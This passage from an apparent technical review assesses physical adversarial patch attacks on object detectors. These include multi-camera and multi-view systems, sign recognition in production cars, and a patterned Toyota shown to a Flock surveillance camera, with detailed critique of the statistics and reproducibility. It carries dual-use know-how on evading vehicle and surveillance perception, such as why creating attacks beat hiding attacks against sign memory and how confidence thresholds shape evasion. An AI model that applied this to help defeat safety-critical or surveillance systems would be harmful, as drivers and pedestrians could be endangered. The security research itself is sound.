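The car's low speed limits what the test shows about danger on a road. The researchers focused on close range because they considered successful attacks at longer distances unlikely to cause significant risk. This is reasonable at 7 km/h, when a car braking hard can stop in about 30 centimetres. At 30 mph, it needs about 15 metres, so a patch that works only in the last 4 metres takes effect too late to prevent the car from stopping. The trial is therefore relevant to a car moving slowly through a car park, but to support a claim about ordinary traffic, it would need to start farther away and show that the detector also misses at longer range.

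### Three cameras in a row

Several cameras can make up for one another's misses, much as successive frames can, but the benefit depends on how the system combines their detections. If the system acts when any camera detects a pedestrian, a hiding attack has to fool every camera. Under the same rule, an attack that creates a false object has to fool only one, so each extra camera gives the attacker another chance.

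In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) created and tested attacks on three webcams, set in a row 70 centimetres apart to imitate the front cameras of a car. Each webcam had its own copy of YOLOv3. They showed the patches on a monitor at three distances, which are 1, 1.5 and 2 metres in the text but 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres in a figure caption.

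A camera counted as fooled if YOLOv3 returned the attacker's class with a score above 0.5. The researchers called an attack strong if it fooled all three cameras, weak if it fooled two and single if it fooled one. They also calculated a robustness score,

$$S=n\,(s_1+s_2+s_3)$$

where n is the number of cameras fooled and s is the score from each camera. The maximum is 9. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 3 × 2.4 = 7.2, but if the third camera returns nothing, the result falls to 2 × 1.7 = 3.4. The score is useful for ranking patches but hides which cameras failed, so the counts are easier to interpret.

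Transcender-MC optimises each patch on rendered 3D objects seen by three virtual cameras at once. It was compared with the single-camera method from *ShapeShifter*, adapted to YOLOv3, using hundreds of patches per method and four target classes: person, car, traffic light and stop sign.

| Result (%) | *ShapeShifter* | Transcender-MC |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled at least one camera | 51 | 71 |
| Fooled all three cameras | 22 | 33 |
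| Fooled all three, as a share of those that fooled at least one | 43 | 46 |

Requiring all three cameras to agree would have stopped more than half of the attacks that fooled at least one. This was true even for Transcender-MC, which had optimised its patches for several cameras. Based on the last row, Transcender-MC seems mainly to have produced more patches that fooled at least one camera. Those patches were only slightly more likely than *ShapeShifter* patches that had fooled one camera to fool the other two.

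In some cases, the target class mattered more than the method. *ShapeShifter* patches fooled all three cameras in 48% of tests when the target was a person and 37% when it was a car, but never when it was a traffic light or stop sign. Răduţoiu and colleagues suggest that the detector's training data may explain this, because people and cars appear in it much more often. For every class and method, the average robustness score was lowest at the farthest position.

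In a harder test, they rendered the patches on tilted objects before showing them on the monitor. On a flat billboard, the share of *ShapeShifter* person patches that fooled all three cameras fell from 48% to 3%, while the share for Transcender-MC was 22%. On a T-shirt, which was not used in optimisation, 15% of Transcender-MC's person patches fooled all three cameras, but less than 3% of its patches for the other classes did.

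Three front cameras would probably help less on a road than they did in the laboratory. At 1 metre, the outer cameras faced the monitor from about 35 degrees to the side. For a sign 20 metres ahead, the same spacing would change the viewing angle by only 2 degrees, so all three cameras would record nearly the same view and tend to fail together. Showing the patches on a monitor also avoided printing errors. The patches made detectors report objects that weren't there, so the results do not measure how well three cameras would protect against a patch that hides a pedestrian.

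### Seven views of one courtyard

Each webcam ran a separate detector, but some surveillance systems combine the images before locating people. In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023) attacked two such models, MVDet and MVDeTr. Both extract features from each camera image, project them onto a shared map of the ground and mark where people are standing. MVDeTr adds a transformer that links evidence between views. The test images came from Wildtrack, a dataset recorded by seven synchronised cameras around a courtyard.

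The researchers first pasted two existing patches, made for single-camera detectors, onto every person in all seven views. They then optimised a new patch against MVDet, using the errors from all the views together. The table shows recall, the percentage of real people detected.

| Patch | MVDet | MVDeTr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 82.6 | 92.9 |
| Natural-looking patch | 65.3 | 92.6 |
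| New patch for MVDet | 27.1 | 93.3 |

Combining views protected well against patches made for one camera, especially in MVDeTr, whose recall fell by less than one point. The damage to MVDet grew with the number of views that contained patches, so clean views helped compensate for attacked ones. But the protection failed when the attacker knew how MVDet combined its views. That attacker's patch had no effect on MVDeTr, so the number of cameras can't explain the difference, and a result for one combined detector doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

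The researchers then made a separate attack for MVDeTr. It used one patch in each view and also disrupted how the transformer linked the views. They report that it reduced recall by 46%. If they calculated the reduction as they did for MVDet, recall fell to about 50%.

They describe the two new attacks as having success rates of 73% and 62%, but these are not shares of people hidden. They are relative falls in multiple object detection accuracy (MODA), which in its standard form is

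$$\mathrm{MODA}=1-\frac{\text{missed people}+\text{false people}}{\text{real people}}$$

For MVDet, MODA fell from 0.873 to 0.229, almost entirely because the model missed more people. For MVDeTr, MODA fell by more than the drop in recall can explain, so the second attack also made the model detect people who weren't there. A test should report missed people and false detections separately, because false detections may alert a guard that something is wrong, while a missed person doesn't appear on the map at all.

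All of this evidence comes from pasted patches, and Tarchoun and colleagues report no control with an unoptimised pattern. The MVDet set-up also favours the attacker. Everyone in the courtyard wears the patch, and it appears in all seven views even though the cameras surround the scene. A person with a patch printed on their chest would show it to only some of the cameras.

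## Commercial products and public demonstrations

In most tests, the researchers could download the detector and run it themselves. Makers of cars and security cameras usually don't disclose the detector or its threshold, and their products may process detections further before producing a result. Outsiders can only put a patch in front of the camera and record what the finished product does.

### Three published attacks on four production cars

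Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested patches on production cars that read road signs with a windscreen camera and show them on the dashboard. Some of the same researchers had run the 2023 simulation of missed stops. Two earlier groups had each tested sign attacks on one commercial model and run each attack once.

The four cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, Wang and colleagues call the cars C1 to C4 and do not reveal which of the five they left out. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

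They chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE. They rebuilt all three from the published descriptions. Compared with the original results, two were about as strong and one was stronger, so weak copies are unlikely to explain failures. They optimised each attack once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN, which gave six patches for each type of sign and 30 combinations of patch, car and sign.

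The researchers tested each combination three times. They drove towards the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h) from about 50 metres away, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and after passing a speed limit sign. No map included these temporary signs, so the cars had to rely on their cameras.

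| Car and sign | Unaltered sign shown | Patches that hid the sign | Sign still in memory after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% when the attacks transferred to other detectors.

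Both successes were on C2's stop sign, and neither could have been predicted from what was known about the attacks. The stickers by Eykholt and colleagues worked when optimised against Faster R-CNN but not against YOLOv5, while the opposite was true of the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. Published transfer rates did not predict success either. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success on a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars. The stickers had the lowest, at 18.9%, yet one version worked. As in the transfer tables for pasted patches, success depended on the combination of patch and victim.

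Even C2's speed limit recognition was unaffected. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune detection separately for each type of sign, and that C2 may be vulnerable because its maker wanted fewer false alarms or uses an older model design. They had no access to the software, so they could not check either idea.

The 6.67% average therefore doesn't describe the risk to any of the cars. For four of the five pairs of car and sign, no patch worked, but an attacker who found the right patch could have hidden C2's stop sign in all three runs. The researchers didn't test an unoptimised sticker, but covering part of that sign was probably not enough to hide it, because four other patches failed on it.

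They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts the sales of all five brands on the list, and they tested only four. By the same calculation, those four account for between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand they left out. They also tested only one model from each brand, and other models may use different software.

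### Systems that store a sign they have detected

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the low success rate to the cars' memory of signs they have already detected. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 responded as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

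To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work throughout the approach, because one short detection is enough to store the sign. A creating attack has to work only once. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of an approach but always works in the second. Its average success rate is 50%, but it would never hide a real sign and would always create a false one. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the average with two new metrics, one for hiding attacks and one for creating (appearing) attacks:

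$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$$

They divide the approach into n distance bands, and f<sub>i</sub> is the share of frames in band i in which the attack works. The detector first finds an unaltered sign at distance d, the car travels at speed v, and a sign must be detected for at least time t to be stored in memory. The car travels vt metres in that time, so the approach contains d/(vt) separate chances to store the sign. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, the attack hides a sign in only 3% of approaches, because it must succeed every time, but creates one in 97%, because a single success is enough.

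The table compares the average per-frame ASR for printed hiding attacks with SysHA, both in percent. The transfer results are averages over six detectors not used to optimise the patches.

| Attack | ASR, full access | SysHA, full access | ASR, transfer | SysHA, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers by Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
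| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

The direction of the change is convincing, but the exact figures depend heavily on t. The tests on the cars showed only that one second is long enough. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack with full access, at 30 mph over the 30 metres they measured, the formula gives about 70% when t is one second and about 0.1% when t is 0.05 seconds. The published 45.1% is an average over that wide range.

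SysHA also counts a late detection as a failed attack. The stickers were weakest between 5 and 10 metres, where they hid the sign in only 10% of frames. A car that detected the sign at that distance would still show it on the dashboard, but at 30 mph it couldn't stop in time. The metric measures whether the sign appears, so it can't replace the braking tests of 2023.

The same reasoning suggests that the slow drives favoured the cars. If detecting the sign for one second is enough for a car to store it, a car covering 50 metres has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph and about four at 30 mph. A patch with an independent 90% success rate at each chance would hide the sign throughout about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Some of the patches that failed on the roof might therefore work at normal speed.

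Memory can't explain every patch failure. C1 did not retain the sign in any memory test, but none of the six patches stopped it from detecting a stop sign, so poor transfer is a more likely explanation for C1's results.

The new metric gives more worrying results for creating attacks. The creating attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* has a SysAA of 64.2% on detectors not used in the optimisation, compared with a SysHA of 12.4% for the paper's hiding attack. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so they did not check whether creating attacks work this well on a commercial product.

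### Three runs with the same outcome

Every combination succeeded in all three runs or in none. Wang and colleagues caution that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination, because the usual tests divide by the variation between runs and there was none. They believe a few more runs would probably not change the results. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed completely.

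The exact method used for the aerial decal that failed 21 times in print also works for three runs. Zero successes in three independent runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. Three successes are compatible with any true rate above 37%, so the paper's description of the attacks on C2 as "highly reliable (100%)" is too strong. The runs for each combination also shared one car, one print and similar light, so they provide less information than three independent runs would.

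### A patterned Toyota at Def Con

On 7 August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, held a public test at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas. His project, noRecognition, generates patterns meant to stop surveillance software from detecting people and vehicles. With the YouTube channel Donut Media, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of these patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose licence plate readers many American police forces use. According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

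This pass was separate from the project's much larger set of digital tests. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports 31.7 million trials on eleven targets, with simulated printing and photography and full access to the models' weights. The best result against a detector taken from a camera in use was 148 misses in 240 cases, or 61.7%, compared with 90% on YOLOv5. TechSpot reports that the project's patterns can defeat all eleven models, but according to Assodigitale, no single pattern has done so.

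The best result from millions of trials is probably partly luck. A pattern with a true success rate of 50% has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of scoring at least 148 out of 240. In a search through 10,000 such patterns, about two would reach that score by chance. A fair estimate of the winning pattern's success rate requires testing it again on new cases.

The digital results may not apply to cars. In June, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) described tests of clothing patterns against person detection and facial recognition but did not mention vehicles.

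Reports also differ on what the eleven models are. TechSpot and Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* call them open-source, while the Czech site Centrum.cz calls them production models. Assodigitale's account suggests a mixture, since it includes both YOLOv5, which anyone can download, and the detector taken from an installed camera. The labels can also overlap, because a commercial camera may run an open-source detector.

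Jalopnik argues that patterns which defeat these models can also fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. This follows only if those products run the same models with the same settings, and none of these reports shows that the camera in Las Vegas did.

A live test avoids this problem by using the actual product, with its own detector, threshold and image processing. Benchmarks can't test undisclosed software, and they can understate a risk as well as overstate it, as the stickers that hid C2's stop sign show. If the reports are accurate, the pass disproves any claim that Flock's software always detects a car in plain view.

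One pass doesn't yield a useful success rate, because a single success is compatible with any true rate above 5%. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* pointed out in August that this was "still a single test" and that the video had not been released. Centrum.cz noted that the project had not published raw logs, a complete recording or an independent audit.

### The September video

Donut Media's video supplied some of the missing details, which made the result look less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes tests of the Yaris in three configurations. The camera identified the unwrapped car as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well.

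It is unclear whether this success was the Def Con pass or a second one. TechSpot had expected the video to show the Def Con test, but Carscoops presents it as a follow-up. The August reports did not mention covered windows, so it is also unclear whether the first success needed them.

Covering the windows added pattern, but it also hid the glass and anything visible through it, both of which may help a detector recognise a car. Plain vinyl might have had much of the same effect, as random noise did on some detectors in the CARLA simulations.

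Swearingen said that the camera saves a photo only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. If so, the wrap only had to lower the score from just over 90% to just under 75%. The project's digital tests used a threshold of 25%, which is much harder for an attacker to get below. The 61.7% from those tests therefore can't be used to predict results on the live camera, where the threshold was easier to beat but the pattern also had to work despite printing, real light and movement.

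Swearingen is the only source for the 75% threshold, and neither Carscoops article includes a response from Flock. The company commented in September on a different story, about hackers who had taken down one of its cameras and copied its data. Its statement in The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) calls the removal and tampering illegal but doesn't address the wrap.

Virgilio's *Elude le telecamere di sorveglianza con un trucco assurdo* covers only the wrap's success at Def Con and omits the failed attempts.

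The project also has a commercial interest in the result. By 31 August, its crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking his best results. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

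### What a demonstration record should contain

A demonstration is more convincing the more its record rules out other explanations for the result. The table lists what the record should contain and compares the car tests with the public accounts of the Flock demonstration.

| Item | Rival explanation it excludes | Car tests | Flock demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with nothing attached | The product would have missed the object anyway | Three per car and sign | At least one |
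| Runs with a control print | Covering the object was enough | None | None reported |
| Repeated passes | The miss was a coincidence | Three per combination | Number not reported |
| Several angles and light levels | The pattern works only in one favourable view | One approach, in sunshine | Not reported |
| Raw output for every image | The camera had a fault, or detected the object without reporting it | Dashboard display only | A score for the unwrapped car, but no logs |
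| Software version and threshold | The result came from an unusual setting or an outdated version | Model year only | Threshold from Swearingen, version not reported |
| All failures | The testers published only their successes | All 30 combinations reported | One failed set-up shown |
| An outside observer | The testers influenced the result or its interpretation | None reported | No independent audit |

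Runs without the pattern are especially important for cameras that often fail by themselves. Jalopnik cites a report from Roseville, California, that the city's Flock cameras read only 29% of plates correctly. A camera can detect a car without reading its plate, so this figure doesn't measure how often the cameras miss whole cars. But the camera that the hackers took down also had more basic faults. The Blaze summarises an analysis by Wired and 404 Media, which found 27,000 errors from a lack of storage space in about three weeks of logs, along with crashes and reboots. A car that passed during a reboot might leave no record, with or without the pattern.

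A demonstration can account for such faults by using two identical cars, one with the pattern and one with a control print covering the same area, including the windows. If the cars pass the camera in random order, faults and changes in the light should affect both about equally. Suppose the camera misses the patterned car in all five of its passes and detects the control car in all five. If the pattern made no difference, a split this complete, in either direction, would occur in only 2 of 252 possible arrangements, or 0.8%. With three passes each, it would occur in 2 of 20, or 10%.

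Establishing a success rate takes more passes than showing that the pattern has some effect. To support a claim that the wrap works at least 90% of the time, a tester would need 29 successes in a row, because a pattern with a lower success rate would have a run that long less than 5% of the time. Those 29 passes, if all made in one lane at noon, would provide no evidence about the next lane or about dusk, so the record should give results separately for each position and light level.

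The raw output is needed because "not detected" can mean several things. In the August reports, the camera recorded the car without classifying it, while in the September reports it "failed to trigger". According to The Blaze, the hackers' camera took roughly 28 to 100 photos whenever something moved into view. It searched them for vehicles, plates and people, and sent cropped images to Flock's servers, which identified the plate number and vehicle model. A pattern could fail to fool the camera but still confuse the servers. It could also work in most of the photos but leave enough others to create a record.

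Scores for each photo would also show how close the result was. If a wrapped car scores 74% against a threshold of 75%, it goes undetected, but a passing cloud might change that. A score of 5% would be much stronger evidence that the wrap works. The software version also matters because the camera receives updates, so a result from August may not apply to the detector it runs in October.

The testers should set the number of passes in advance and publish every result, to guard against selective reporting. The failure with only the bodywork covered is one of the most informative results in the September video, because it shows that the pattern did not work when it covered most of the car.

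An observer with no stake in the product could choose the order of the passes, film without interruption and copy the logs directly from the camera. Swearingen could then keep his strongest patterns secret while the observer confirmed their effect in that test. A second team would still need the pattern file to repeat the test.

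## Repeating published attacks

Academic papers usually provide more material for repeating an attack than noRecognition does, from a picture of the patch to the full code. The material a second team uses determines what it can confirm by repeating the attack.

Rerunning the released code checks whether it produces the published numbers. An exact match is unlikely, because optimisation involves random choices. When Shrestha and colleagues reran the optimisation of their decal with the printer's colours, the result had an ASR of 15.1% on the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, compared with 12.7% to 17.2% in three other runs. The eight ink colours weren't exactly the same either, because the step that picks them has no fixed random seed.

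Reruns can also weaken a finding. In a single run of each decal, the decal with the printer's colours beat the decal with digital colours on all six segmentation models that don't use prompts. Three runs of each confirmed that lead on only three of the six models. A mistake in the code, however, will recur in every run.

Reprinting the same patch for a new trial tests whether the original result depended on the first team's printer, camera or volunteers. If the patch works again, that is good evidence that the result did not depend on them. A failure is harder to interpret because the reprint may be a poor copy.

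Remaking the attack means optimising a new patch from the published description and testing it with new equipment. Success supports the claim that the method works in general, not just for one lucky pattern, but a failure may only mean that the second team made a weak patch. The 2024 tests on production cars reduced doubt about the quality of the rebuilt attacks by comparing them with the original results.

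### Two clothing trials from 2020

The best-known attempt to reprint other people's patches involves clothing. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Kaidi Xu and colleagues (2020) put a rectangular patch on the front of a T-shirt. They simulated the stretching and creasing of cloth during optimisation with a smooth mathematical warp called a thin-plate spline. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Zuxuan Wu and colleagues (2020) tested a large poster and a long-sleeved top. Mirror images of the patch on the sleeves gave the pattern more area.

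Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, lists approximate attack success rates from both trials. The printed T-shirt's rate was 63% on YOLOv2 and 52% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 79% and 65% in digital tests. The printed top's rate was 50% on YOLOv2 but about zero on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The poster's rate was 70% on YOLOv2, 40% on YOLOv3 and 10% on Faster R-CNN. Niederhut took the T-shirt figures from the 2019 preprint rather than the version published in 2020, and his list doesn't include the place or distance for any of the tests.

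### Shirts printed from screenshots

Niederhut took a screenshot of each patch from the paper's PDF instead of using the original patch file. He zoomed in until the patch filled the window, then had the screenshot printed on a shirt. He also copied a pattern from *InvisibiliTee* (2022) that its creators had tested only digitally.

One person wore each shirt on a residential pavement, two metres from a phone camera, and turned about 20 degrees to each side. Each video lasted about six seconds and gave roughly 200 frames. The confidence threshold was 0.4. The control shirt had a black and white checkerboard on the front. In the table, a dash means Niederhut's list has no printed result for that combination.

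| Pattern | Detector | Original printed ASR (%) | ASR of the copy (%) | Mean score, checkerboard | Mean score, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 63 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial T-shirt | YOLOv3 | – | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial T-shirt | Faster R-CNN | 52 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Invisibility Cloak | YOLOv2 | 50 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Invisibility Cloak | YOLOv3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
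| Invisibility Cloak | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| InvisibiliTee | YOLOv2 | – | 0 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| InvisibiliTee | YOLOv3 | – | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| InvisibiliTee | Faster R-CNN | – | 0 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Only two of the nine zeros, those for the T-shirt and the cloak on YOLOv2, clearly contradict the original trials. The cloak's zeros on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN agree with the rates in Niederhut's own list, and *InvisibiliTee* had no printed result for comparison. According to Niederhut, Xu and colleagues found that their attacks usually had single-digit success rates when transferred to another detector, so the T-shirt's 52% on Faster R-CNN was presumably for a patch optimised against that detector. Niederhut printed only one of their patches, which could hardly have matched their rates on both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN.

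Niederhut's copies may have been too poor to work. The T-shirt patch measured 38 by 20 centimetres, which looked smaller than the original in photographs. In another of his tests, printing a patch at about half the area cut its attack success rate from 43% to 22%, so a smaller print could explain part of the failure but probably not all of it. His printing company also had trouble producing patterns at the right size, and the colours may have changed because the patterns were printed from screenshots of figures on a different printer.

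Lost resolution is another possible cause. When Niederhut shrank his test photographs to half their width and height, the success rate of a pattern he had designed himself fell from 89% to 79%. At a quarter of their width and height, it fell to 7%. He suggests that smaller pictures in the PDFs could have done similar damage to the copied patches. The damage would depend heavily on how far those pictures had been shrunk, and the comparison is imperfect because shrinking a photograph also blurs the person and the background.

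The 89% result shows that the filming and the detector could register a successful attack. It doesn't show whether a pattern still works after being copied from a PDF, because Niederhut had his own pattern in digital form. He could have tested that step directly by also printing a screenshot of his pattern. If the screenshot had still worked, the other failures would be much harder to blame on copying.

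The test was also small. Each shirt had one wearer and one short video, so the 200 frames are close to a single trial. By the upper bound used for the aerial decal, one failure is compatible with a true success rate of up to 95%. The light had also changed with the season by the time Niederhut filmed the copies. His table gives the checkerboard control the same YOLOv2 score as in his first experiment, which suggests that he didn't film it again in the new light.

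Niederhut acknowledges most of these problems and does not claim to have refuted the earlier papers. He did show that he could not reproduce the reported effect from a published picture alone. His paper also introduces a competing pattern, which looks better if the older ones fail.

### Remaking the 2019 patch

Another of Niederhut's experiments is a more useful repeat, although he presents it as a test of patch size. He made new patches for YOLOv2 using the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, who had published a video of their printed patch but no physical success rate. One of his patches, printed at 35 by 25 centimetres on a T-shirt, hid the wearer in 43% of frames, while the checkerboard hid them in none. So the claim that such a patch can hide a person in front of a real camera held up with a new pattern, garment and camera.

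A second patch made with the same method had an ASR of only 0% as a large print and 2% as a small one. Niederhut had simulated it at a smaller size during optimisation, 20% of the person's box instead of 30%. A team that tested only this patch might have concluded that the 2019 method doesn't work on clothing.

### Old patches as rivals in new papers

Researchers also retest old patches in papers that introduce new ones, and they want their own patch to perform better. They choose the photographs, detectors and measure of success, and sometimes they have to remake the older patch. Retests of the patch by Thys and colleagues show how much these choices matter. The table gives YOLOv2's score for finding people, in percent, in three digital retests. The first two papers report AP and the third reports mAP.

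| Retest | Photographs | Random noise | 2019 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagley and colleagues | INRIA | 92 | 25 |
| *DOEPatch* | INRIA | 77 | Under 14 |
| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* | Eight other datasets | 82 | 76 |

In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) used patches that other researchers had released. They report that their own best patch was slightly weaker than the 2019 one on YOLOv2. This retest is particularly credible because the result went against their interest. Together with Bagley and colleagues' result, it confirms that the 2019 patch works well when pasted into the kind of photographs used to make it.

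*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports a much weaker effect for the 2019 patch, which lowered mAP by only about five points more than noise did. Seven of the eight datasets contain driving scenes, in which pedestrians usually cover a small part of a large image. The paper's new patch, P3A, was optimised using simulations of such images, so the test suits it. The comparison is fair for driving scenes, but it doesn't mean that the earlier result on INRIA was wrong.

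The 2020 clothing patches did little better in the same test, with ASRs on YOLOv2 of 23% for the T-shirt and 24% for the cloak, compared with 17% for noise. Seven of the eleven rival patches made for YOLOv2 had a higher ASR on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv2, including the T-shirt patch, which reached 37%. This is odd because a patch normally works best on the detector it was made for. P3A followed the normal pattern, with 80% on YOLOv2 and 53% on Faster R-CNN.

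One explanation is that the YOLOv2 in this test had different weights from the versions the rival teams used. In the benchmark by Labarbarie and colleagues, such a change removed almost all of an attack's effect. Another explanation is that some of the rival patches were copies that worked less well than the originals. The researchers used released patches where they could and remade the rest from the published descriptions, so readers need to know which ones they remade.

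Bagley and colleagues show how much remaking a published patch can distort a comparison. They tested the original 2019 patch and a new one made by the same method, but without the penalty for unprintable colours. YOLOv2's AP was 45% with the remake and 25% with the original. Their own best patch lowered AP by 9 points more than the original did, but by 28 points more than the remake.

They also tested the 2019 patch on the five sizes of YOLOv5, a detector released after the patch. The table gives AP for people in percent and, for comparison, includes the superpixel patch that did best on YOLOv2.

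| YOLOv5 version | Random noise | 2019 patch | Superpixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 92 | 35 | 34 |
| Small | 94 | 33 | 44 |
| Medium | 97 | 74 | 66 |
| Large | 86 | 75 | 69 |
| Extra large | 88 | 81 | 78 |

The 2019 patch was strong against the two smallest versions of YOLOv5 but had much less effect on the others, so whether it "works on YOLOv5" depends on the version. Bagley and colleagues describe their patches as transferring better overall, but the 2019 patch was more effective than theirs on YOLOv5 small.

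Some retests also use a patch in a way its designers didn't intend. Niederhut's list includes a 2020 attack with patches on both shirt and trousers, which left Faster R-CNN with an AP of about 19% in a test with printed patches. When Tan and colleagues pasted the released patch into INRIA photographs, AP fell by only 6 points, which they attribute to differences in the dataset. Another patch they tested for comparison came from a method for making textures that cover clothing and work from many angles, but pasted images mostly can't show that advantage.

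Retests with printed or displayed patches cost more, and they often leave out rival attacks. Tan and colleagues printed only their own three designs, citing time and money. The driving paper included three printed rivals but reported only one result for each.

### Errors that look like results

Repeating an attack with different equipment and software can also reveal errors that neither the first team nor its readers would notice. Shrestha and colleagues disclose four faults they found while building the software for their physical trial. Each fault produced a wrong but plausible value without stopping the program.

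- The program that works out the camera's position from printed markers chose the wrong calculation when it had three markers.
- The program failed to read the lens data stored in the photograph file and substituted an assumed field of view.
- The plan for taking the photographs gave a decal size from the settings file instead of the size of the actual patch.
- The default settings for finding the markers didn't work at the marker size that the team's own procedure had calculated.

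The field-of-view fault shows how such an error could change a conclusion. The team estimated the distance to each model vehicle from its length in the photograph:

$$d=\frac{fL}{L_{\text{px}}},\qquad f=\frac{W}{2\tan(\text{FOV}/2)}$$

Here L is the vehicle's real length, L<sub>px</sub> its length in pixels, W the width of the image in pixels and f the focal length in pixels. If a camera takes images 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, but the program uses 84 degrees, the calculated focal length is 711 pixels instead of 1,109. A photograph equivalent to a height of 50 metres then appears to come from 32 metres.

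In the simulated near-vertical tests on SegFormer-B0, the decal's ASR was about 4% above 50 metres and 18% between 30 and 40 metres. With the wrong height, a tester would compare the printed decal's ASR with the 18% figure and might report a digital-to-physical gap caused entirely by the software. Rerunning the same code would repeat the error, but a second team that measured the height directly would probably notice it.

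The wrong decal size could be just as harmful. If the plan specified 1.2 metres for a patch optimised at 2 metres, the printed decal would have only 36% of the intended area, and its failure would look like evidence that the attack doesn't work when printed.

Tests with a known answer are the best protection against setup errors. The team's printed marker frame should have been as wide as it was high, but its measured ratio was 0.55 at every distance. They found that someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly, so they used the vehicle's length instead. In the simulator, they placed nine markers at known positions and checked where they appeared in the images. This revealed an offset of about 40 metres between the coordinates the simulator reported for objects and those it used for the camera. Correcting the offset reduced the average error to less than one pixel.

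Mistakes in the comparison can also go unnoticed. An earlier version of the decal study compared two patches meant to differ only in colour, but they also differed in task, optimisation budget, batch size and design size. Earlier versions also scored different runs on different subsets of the images, so their success rates weren't comparable. The team corrected both problems and rescored the main results on all 2,534 images. Admitting this kind of error would make very few papers look worse, and it helps other teams learn where to check.

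### What a second team needs

To repeat a published attack, a second team most needs the patch file, at full resolution and without lossy compression. For a printed trial, the team also needs the patch's physical size and position, the printer and material, and ideally a photograph of a colour chart printed on the same printer. With this information, Niederhut could have avoided most of the doubts about his copies.

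To repeat an attack, a second team needs the detector's name, weights file, confidence threshold and non-max suppression setting, and the exact way the software resizes images. Niederhut points out that two common programs may resize the same photograph differently, which could matter for a pattern as sensitive to resizing as his.

To reproduce the attack, the team also needs the optimisation code, the training images, the random seeds and the full range of simulated views. A record of the loss at each step helps too, because a rising loss can show that a run has failed, as it did against UPerNet-Swin-T.

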